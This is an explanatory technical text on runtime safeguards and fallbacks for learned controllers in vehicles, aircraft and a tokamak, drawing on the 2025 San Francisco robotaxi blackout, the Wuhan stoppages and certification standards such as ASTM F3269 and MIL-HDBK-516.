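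The new international rules do not set one. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for a regulation on driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. The United States belongs to a parallel agreement, under which each country decides how to bring the rules into its own law (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

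The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". According to proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the rules specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. The guidance gives examples ranging from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. The engineering society SAE pointed out that manufacturers must therefore report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, 2026). SAE has also proposed guidance that vehicles must aim for a safe location (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). The forum may vote on the guidance in March 2027.

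Another draft rule would keep a vehicle stationary after a collision until a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, objects that in many parts of the United States such an agent may take a long time to arrive.

凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a version of China's draft mandatory standard, completed in June, that requires a vehicle to handle the situation with its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Under California's rules, a fleet operator must direct its vehicles to leave or avoid an area when an emergency official requests it, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*.

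### What must trigger the fallback

The safeguard has to start fail-safe behaviour when it forecasts danger, and also when it can no longer make a forecast or act on one.

| Event | How the system detects it | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A sensor stops or repeats old data | the time stamp is too old | use other sensors and slow down, or hand over to the backup |
| The solver is late | its deadline passes | continue the last valid plan |
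| No plan satisfies the constraints | the solver reports failure | continue the last valid plan if its assumptions still hold, otherwise hand over to the backup |
| The supervisor is silent | a watchdog timer expires | start the backup without the supervisor |
| A remote operator does not answer | a time limit on the request passes | leave the traffic lane and park |
| Energy is low | the reserve no longer covers the route to a safe state with a margin | go there now |

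The fail-safe response must not depend on the component that has failed, as in Fallback-Safe MPC. More triggers for this response cause more unnecessary stops, some of which attackers can provoke.

### Watchdog timers

A watchdog timer is a countdown, preferably in separate hardware, that the supervisor resets after every completed check. If the reset does not arrive in time, the watchdog starts the backup.

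Suppose the braking vehicle's supervisor sends a reset every 0.1 s and the watchdog waits 0.25 s, so it tolerates one missing reset but not two. In the worst case, the supervisor measures the vehicle just outside the braking threshold, sends its reset 0.2 s later and then crashes. The watchdog expires 0.25 s after that reset, and the brakes need another 0.2 s. The total delay is 0.65 s instead of the usual 0.5 s, so the threshold at 20 m/s has to rise from 43.3 to 46.3 m.

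A shorter countdown would stop the vehicle in less distance but cause more false stops. If the computer misses one deadline in 10,000, a watchdog that tolerates no missed resets stops the vehicle about every 17 minutes. One that tolerates a single miss would stop it about every 116 days if the misses were independent, but they usually are not, because an overloaded processor tends to miss several in a row.

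The watchdog detects when the supervisor stops sending its reset signal, but it can't detect wrong outputs. The supervisor's program can even get stuck while still sending the signal, so it should send the signal only at the end of a full check. Some watchdogs also send the supervisor a small calculation that it can complete correctly only if its program is running in the right order.

### Shared causes of failure

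If a watchdog shares a power supply with the supervisor, a blown fuse can disable both. The backup therefore needs its own power, computer and connection to the brakes. In the parking and emergency brakes of heavy trucks, air pressure holds back strong springs, which apply the brakes if pressure is lost. This works because stopping is an acceptable default. Aircraft controls have no such default, so another computer has to take over when one fails. Two computers can be enough if a faulty one reliably shuts itself down, but if it might keep sending wrong commands, three are needed to outvote it, as with sensors.

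Even a small proportion of shared failures can cancel most of the benefit of a second layer. Let p be the probability that one layer fails in a given hour, and β the fraction of failures whose cause disables both layers. The probability of losing both is then approximately

βp + (1 − β)²p².

Suppose each of two layers fails in one hour out of 10,000. If their failures are independent, both fail in one hour out of 100 million. If 1% of the failures have a shared cause, both fail in about one hour out of a million, which is 100 times as often. Making each layer ten times more reliable would then reduce the joint risk by a factor of ten, compared with 100 for independent layers.

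A shared model is a less obvious common cause of failure than a shared sensor. If the designers of the learned controller and the supervisor both assume that the vehicle can brake at 6 m/s², both layers will allow it to brake too late on a wet road, where it cannot slow down that quickly. The layers' agreement is no evidence that the assumption is right. Two separately trained networks can likewise miss the same obstacle if neither training set contained anything like it.

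### TCV pulse 87970

Independent layers can also interfere with each other. *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control* (Wang, Mele and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that converts a desired plasma shape into target currents for TCV's magnet coils. Conventional controllers then regulate those currents and the plasma's position, so machine protection can be placed between the network and the hardware.

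For pulse 87970, the researchers added a simple supervisor that could end the plasma early. A transformer coil drives the plasma current by changing its magnetic flux, and it can no longer sustain the current once the flux reaches its limit. The supervisor raised an alarm when the remaining flux fell below a threshold. The researchers chose this trigger because it was a convenient way to demonstrate an early shutdown, not because they expected an emergency.

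1. The low-flux alarm went off.
2. The supervisor abandoned the original plan and requested a ramp-down of the plasma current and elongation.
3. The plasma followed, and both quantities fell in a controlled way.
4. The rapid change in current triggered the disruption detector of the separate machine-protection system.
5. That system disabled hardware, and the plasma disrupted.

The shutdown was going well until the protection system intervened. A sudden fall in current is normally good evidence of a plasma disruption, but here the supervisor had requested it. In simulation, the same alarm had led to a controlled termination, presumably because the simulation did not include the protection system's response.

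Each layer should therefore signal its actions to the others. Suppose the original plan holds the current at 200,000 amperes, and the detector tolerates a deviation of 40,000. If the supervisor requests a reduction of 1,000 amperes per millisecond, a detector that still uses the original plan will intervene after 40 ms, even if the plasma current follows the request exactly. A detector that receives the new target can compare the measured current with that instead, and will still respond if the current collapses faster than requested.

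Switching the detector off during a ramp-down would be a bad solution because plasmas often disrupt then. The announced ramp-down also needs limits, because a faulty supervisor could otherwise request a fall so steep that the detector would treat a real disruption as normal. A careful design would cap the rate and require the protection system to acknowledge the new target before the ramp-down begins. If no acknowledgement arrived, the supervisor could choose a slower ramp-down that stays within the detector's original limits.

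### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo operated about 1,000 driverless taxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). The cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The operator advises the car but does not drive it.

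Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the resulting backlog left some cars waiting in traffic. Waymo eventually paused the service, had the cars pull over and returned them to their depots in waves.

KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stood still for at least two minutes. That is more than the local fleet, so the figure is probably a count of stops, not cars. The Voice of San Francisco reports almost 1,600 "stoppages". If most stops happened at dark signals, there was about one long stop for every four or five successful crossings. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, lists at least 63 manual retrievals. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two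 fires, one of them at the substation. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders.

Outside experts suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, since the blackout also disrupted cellular networks. Waymo has consistently blamed the backlog, which is plausible, but the company has not published the data needed to check this explanation. In either case, the power failure was a shared cause, because it left cars needing help in hundreds of places at once and may have weakened their means of getting it.

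### Human confirmation has limited capacity

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly such a system can seize up. Suppose 1,000 cars each reach a dark signal every two minutes of driving and ask for confirmation at one in five, so each car drives for ten minutes between requests. Twenty operators answer two requests a minute each, or 40 in total. With N cars, Z minutes of driving between requests and a maximum of X answers a minute, the average stop in an overloaded system lasts

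N/X − Z = 1000/40 − 10 = 15 minutes.

At any moment, about 600 of the 1,000 cars are standing still.

| Operators | Signals that lead to a request | Cars standing still | Average stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 5 | 600 | 15 min |
| 40 | 1 in 5 | 200 | 2.5 min |
| 20 | 1 in 20 | about 12 | about 0.5 min |

Reducing how often the cars request help shortens delays far more than doubling the staff does. The calculation doesn't even include the congestion that stopped cars cause. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so operators may have to free the cars in a particular order, and a poor system for assigning requests can make the delays keep growing.

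Confirmation capacity is therefore limited, and designers should calculate demand for the worst hour rather than the average day. KQED reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide. That may be plenty when requests are scattered, but it doesn't show whether the operators could handle an outage that affects a whole city. Each request also needs a deadline early enough that the car still has room to park on its own if no answer comes.

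Waymo has since reduced the demand. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars no longer need to ask at dark signals. Waymo has also given its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for ranking urgent problems. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or when the company would add capacity. Since July 2026, California law has required a hotline that connects first responders to a human within 30 seconds.

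The fleet-wide message removes a bottleneck, but it adds another thing that all the cars depend on. It has to reach them while networks may be failing, and a wrong message could affect every car at once. The cars also make more crossings without confirmation, relying on their own decisions, which Waymo had originally considered worth checking.

### When a whole fleet uses the same fallback

On 31 March 2026, between 80 and 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped on main roads in Wuhan, China. According to 凤凰网, the cars lost contact with the company's cloud system and responded by stopping where they were. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, and one passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries and said their preliminary finding was a system failure. Baidu had not published the cause by September, when FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启*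 (2026) reported that the service had partly resumed in the outer districts.

If the account of lost contact is right, each car may have carried out its fallback as designed. A single stopped taxi is a nuisance, but a hundred stopped on the ring roads can block ambulances and the crews sent to recover the cars.

A car that stops and waits can drain the battery it needs for a fallback such as parking itself. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, describes how idling Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours during the gridlock of 4 July in San Francisco. A car with 5% of its battery left can still park itself, so it should do so then.

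Operators can also restrict service before the cars get into trouble. When a storm approached on 18 November, Waymo reduced its fleet and then paused the service at about 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Some cars still got stuck on flooded streets, but a smaller fleet limits how many can stall. Two days later, Anderson (2026) reported in *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* that the company had paused freeway driving nationwide because its cars struggled with construction zones and emergency vehicles.

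Testing one car at a time would not have revealed the problems in San Francisco or Wuhan. Engineers need to simulate the fallback with the whole fleet, for example by cutting the mobile network across a city at rush hour, and measure how many roads remain open and how long an ambulance takes to get through. Two months before the blackout, the legal scholar Matthew Wansley and his co-author recommended that regulators require robotaxi companies to run such exercises (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

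## Testing a safeguard and judging the evidence

A city-wide exercise can show how a fleet behaves once its fallback has started, but not whether each car computes its stopping distance correctly or has a fast enough watchdog. An assessor, such as a regulator or an independent engineer, therefore has to break "this safeguard works" into separate claims and ask for evidence of each.

### Five claims and their evidence

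| Claim | Suitable evidence | Question for the braking vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| The safe state is right | hazard analysis, expert review, field records | Is a standstill harmless just past a bend? |
| The recoverable set is valid | proof, plus measurements that support its model | Do the brakes deliver 6 m/s² on every permitted road? |
| Warnings arrive in time | worst-case timing analysis, tests on the real computer | Can the total delay ever exceed 0.5 s? |
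| The backup works from every state where the supervisor may call it | proof, fault injection, hardware tests | Does full braking work at the very edge of the set? |
| The layers do not interfere | analysis of the signals between them, fault injection in the complete system | Does a requested stop set off another protection system? |

One kind of evidence cannot replace another. A proof that the vehicle can stop within v²/(2b) does not apply if worn brakes deliver less than the assumed deceleration b. Measuring 10,000 cycles with a longest delay of 0.48 s does not establish a limit of 0.5 s, because a late sensor reading may never have coincided with a busy processor during those cycles. A worst-case timing analysis calculates an upper bound on the time each step takes on the actual hardware.

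In fault injection, engineers freeze a sensor, delay the solver or crash the supervisor. They learn most when the fault occurs at the edge of the recoverable set, since a sensor that freezes 200 m before the obstacle leaves plenty of time to recover. A hazard analysis can supply the list of faults to inject. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) examines the signals in an aircraft that a neural network flies in formation with another aircraft. For the signal from the network to the safeguard, it considers both an unsafe command and a missing one. It recommends checking whether the network can finish computing in the time available on the flight hardware.

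The claims must also use the same numbers. If hardware tests find a delay of 0.7 s, the braking threshold of 43.3 m is wrong, even though nobody has found an error in the proof behind it.

### Testing the whole loop

Engineers can easily run a monitor on recorded data, but the recording continues as if nobody had responded to the alarm. In operation, each intervention changes the states the learned controller encounters afterwards. Suppose the backup slows the vehicle to 3 m/s behind a parked lorry and then returns control. The learned controller must now pull around the lorry from that speed, which it may never have done in training because it never slowed down that much on its own. If it does this badly, the backup has to intervene again, but a test on the recording would have shown only the first alarm.

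Early interventions can also make later ones unnecessary, as in Tsai and Hariri's highway simulations. A count of alarms on recorded data may therefore be too high or too low.

Testing a network alone can also be misleading. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) compares two networks that estimate a taxiing aircraft's position from camera images. One had a small bias on one side of the centreline, and the other made large errors far from it on the opposite side. Both performed satisfactorily in the full simulation because the steering controller tolerated their errors.

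A sensible sequence is to test the loop in simulation, then with the real computer connected to a simulated plant, and finally on the real machine in conditions where a failure would do little harm. The last stage matters because a simulation can omit a whole layer, as the simulation for the failed shutdown on TCV apparently did.

### What to measure

Task success is a poor measure of a safeguard because a good controller may succeed without its help. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) proposes measuring the quality of the interventions too. The paper, written by the head of the company STATE16, defines a silent failure as an action that the safeguard permits although it is unsafe or insufficiently supported by evidence. In one example, a warehouse robot needs 0.95 m to stop but has only 0.8 m of reliably measured clearance. If the safeguard lets the robot continue and the aisle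 happens to be empty, the statistics show no accident, but the decision still counts as a failure.

An assessor should ask for these measures together.

| Measure | How to report it |
|---|---|
| Harm avoided | harm without the safeguard minus harm with it, in the same scenarios |
| Missed hazards | share of hazards with no warning or a late one |
| False alarms | number per operating hour, separately for each type of response |
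| Lead time | the whole distribution, especially the shortest values |
| Size of corrections | how often and how far the safeguard changes commands |
| Lost performance | extra travel time, energy or unfinished missions |

A vehicle kept in its garage would score perfectly on the first three measures, and only the measure of lost performance would show the problem. The measure of harm avoided has to account for harm that the safeguard causes, such as rear-end collisions after false alarms. Frequent large corrections suggest that the learned controller depends on the safeguard in normal operation, which leaves less protection if the safeguard fails.

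An average lead time can hide late warnings, which matter most. If nine warnings come 3.2 s ahead and one comes 1.2 s ahead, the average is 3 s. The braking vehicle needs 2.17 s, so one warning in ten is too late.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p each time the system needs it, and engineers test it in n independent runs. The probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

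(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands, the engineers need about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, and they need about 47,000 runs in total. Even a safeguard that fails a tenth as often as claimed has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs, so an assessor should agree beforehand on what happens after a failure.

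The time required depends on the plant. He and Schumann's simulator takes about three minutes for each run down the runway, so 30,000 runs would take 1,500 hours, or about two months on one computer. Waiting for 30,000 demands in ordinary operation takes far longer. If the vehicle needs its safeguard once in 100 hours, it would have to drive for three million hours. To support a claim that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours by testing alone, the system would have to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

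Engineers can find faults in fewer runs by concentrating on difficult cases. For example, a method by He and Schumann chooses new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. This is a good way to discover failures, but the 3/n rule does not apply to the results because the rule requires runs drawn at random from the conditions the claim covers.

The rule also requires independent runs. Suppose the 30,000 runs consist of 300 road layouts, each repeated 100 times with different sensor noise. If the layout alone determines whether the safeguard fails, the engineers have run only 300 independent tests, and the upper bound is 1% instead of 0.01%.

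A bound on the failure rate calculated from simulated runs applies only to the simulator. If the simulated brakes never overheat, even a million more runs won't show what happens when real brakes overheat. Engineers can reduce this uncertainty by comparing simulated runs with real ones, particularly rare and violent ones, but no formula converts a simulated failure rate into a real one.

Changing conditions weaken the inference further. A test on last year's roads may not represent this year's traffic, and a retrained controller may approach the obstacle in ways the old one never did. A proof that covers every possible command still holds after retraining, but the test statistics may not, because the new controller can change how often the system needs the safeguard and from which states.

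The F-16's collision-avoidance system uses no machine learning, as *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out. The system's field record is therefore much stronger evidence for an automatic recovery manoeuvre than for a learned monitor or backup.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a faster way to estimate a network's failure rate. Their method slightly disturbs an input many times, records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time, fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates how often they would exceed a threshold. In a comparison they cite, the estimates for small collision-avoidance networks were within 1% of an exact count and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. If 1% means one percentage point, the error could be up to 100 times the failure rate in the example above.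 The method also assumes that the confidence values follow a normal distribution, possibly after a transformation, and it tests only the network, not the whole control loop.

### What ASTM F3269 requires

For uncrewed aircraft, the most directly relevant standard is F3269. The standards body ASTM published its current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), in November 2021, and ASTM's contents list for May 2026 still includes that edition. It applies to functions that nobody has developed to the usual aviation standards, including learned controllers. Designers must

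- build each part of the safeguard to the level of assurance that the aircraft's specification demands
- quantify all delays, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery
- prevent harmful jolts when control changes hands
- detect and handle failures of the safeguard's own components
- calculate where the safeguard works, and use the system only there.

ASTM calls the last item coverage. With M for the states in which at least one monitor demonstrably works, and R for those in which at least one backup does, the coverage is

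M ∩ R,

the states that belong to both. If the vehicle's monitor works only in daylight and its backup only on dry roads, the coverage is dry roads in daylight, and something must stop the vehicle from driving at dusk or in the rain. The formula does not check that the monitor and the backup deal with the same hazard, so an assessor has to do that separately.

Some of the measures above are optional under the ASTM standard, which advises designers to define an acceptable false-alarm rate, prevent frequent switching and avoid using a safeguard to make up for a poor controller. A safeguard could therefore comply with the standard and still interrupt so often that operators switch it off.

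F3269 also describes a switch that passes on the output of exactly one source, either the learned controller or a backup. A predictive safety filter does not fit this description neatly because it modifies commands. Its designers would probably have to treat the filter as a backup and justify that choice.

### An assurance argument for a neural controller

Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap*, worked out how an aircraft with such a filter could meet the US military's airworthiness criteria, MIL-HDBK-516C, which implicitly assume that engineers can verify the controller directly. They examined sections 14 and 15 and found that a complex network could not practically meet two criteria in the usual way. Criterion 14.3.3 covers software that contributes to hazards, and 15.2.3 covers the plan for verifying the integrated system.

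For these two criteria, they wrote an assurance argument, a tree of claims in which each branch ends in evidence.

1. Every command from the network passes through the filter.
2. The filter outputs only commands that satisfy its barrier functions, and a reliable algorithm can find such a command in time.
3. The barrier functions correctly represent the safety limits.
4. Some command always satisfies all the barrier functions together.
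5. The implementation contains no faults that would invalidate these steps.

Step 4 is easy to overlook. One barrier function might require the vehicle to brake hard for an obstacle while another forbids hard braking because a car is close behind. Each could be correct alone, but together they would leave the filter with no permitted command.

The argument requires 51 pieces of evidence. Mathematical analysis is the largest category, with 11 entries, while simulation results account for five and performance testing for one. To support the barrier functions, engineers must supply evidence including reviewed models of the aircraft, limits on disturbances, known control delays and simulations of extreme cases. The claim that the safety limits are correct rests on a specification, peer review and official approval.

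This is a detailed template, but not a certificate for an aircraft. The argument satisfies criterion 14.3.3 only for hazards that the filter's limits cover, and it assumes that the actuators carry out commands correctly. Rowanhill and colleagues also did not have time to analyse other relevant sections, including those on systems and control behaviour.

A new edition of the handbook has since appeared, on 29 May 2026, according to the consultancy Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026). The new edition replaces the old criterion statements with a standard and a method of compliance, and separates the checks needed before flight testing from later ones. Anyone using the 2023 argument would have to match it to the new text. The US Air Force had already warned in *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022)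 that learned software typically does not meet all of the handbook's software expectations. It advised aircraft programmes to agree on special architectures and criteria early, whichever version of the handbook they use.

### European guidance and evidence from operation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) places more weight on how developers build the learned component. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists four parts of its approach: trustworthiness analysis, AI assurance, human factors and safety risk mitigation. A runtime safeguard belongs mainly to risk mitigation. Under EASA's 2021 guidance, as He and Schumann describe it, applicants first assess the evidence about the network's training and explainability, then decide whether they need further mitigation. F3269 allows a controller with no development records,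 so the same safeguard may need much more supporting evidence in Europe.

Much of the European framework was still a proposal in September 2026. EASA's *Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2026) lists a final concept paper from March 2024, proposed specifications from November 2025 and a proposed new concept paper from June 2026. The June paper covers reinforcement learning and operations without a human present, and EASA accepted comments on it until 12 August. EASA told Halldale in *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal will link the general AI specifications to existing aviation rules.

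EASA suggests that authorities ask whether the tests cover abnormal and extreme conditions, whether the human's expected role is realistic, and how operators will detect changes in data or performance after deployment. Under a 2025 notice from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, applicants who replace an existing method with AI must also consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable, and may then have to show that the new system is at least equivalent.

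UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, provides a way to keep testing safety claims while the vehicles are in service. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) explain the standard's safety performance indicators. Each indicator attaches a measurable threshold to a claim, and crossing it counts as evidence against the claim. Leading indicators, such as uncertain classifications, can give a warning before any harm occurs, while lagging indicators count accidents or system failures. Reports under the new UN rules could supply some of the lagging indicators.

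Herd and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated traffic-cone detector, which had found 2,334 cones and missed 106 in earlier tests. After one more miss, an ordinary statistical update would lower the estimated detection rate only from 95.62% to 95.58%, hardly enough to prompt an investigation. Their method therefore lowers confidence sharply after a violation and raises it gradually while there are none. The designers choose the size of the penalty, so the resulting number is not a failure rate. The method also assumes that successive periods of driving are independent, which would not hold in a long roadworks zone or a week of fog.

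For the braking vehicle, the deceleration measured in every hard stop would be a useful leading indicator. A single reading of 5 m/s² on a road where the designers assumed 6 m/s² would contradict the claim about the recoverable set, even if the vehicle stopped far from any obstacle. The operator could then lower the speed limit on similar roads and recalculate the set before an emergency stop requires more braking than the vehicle can achieve.
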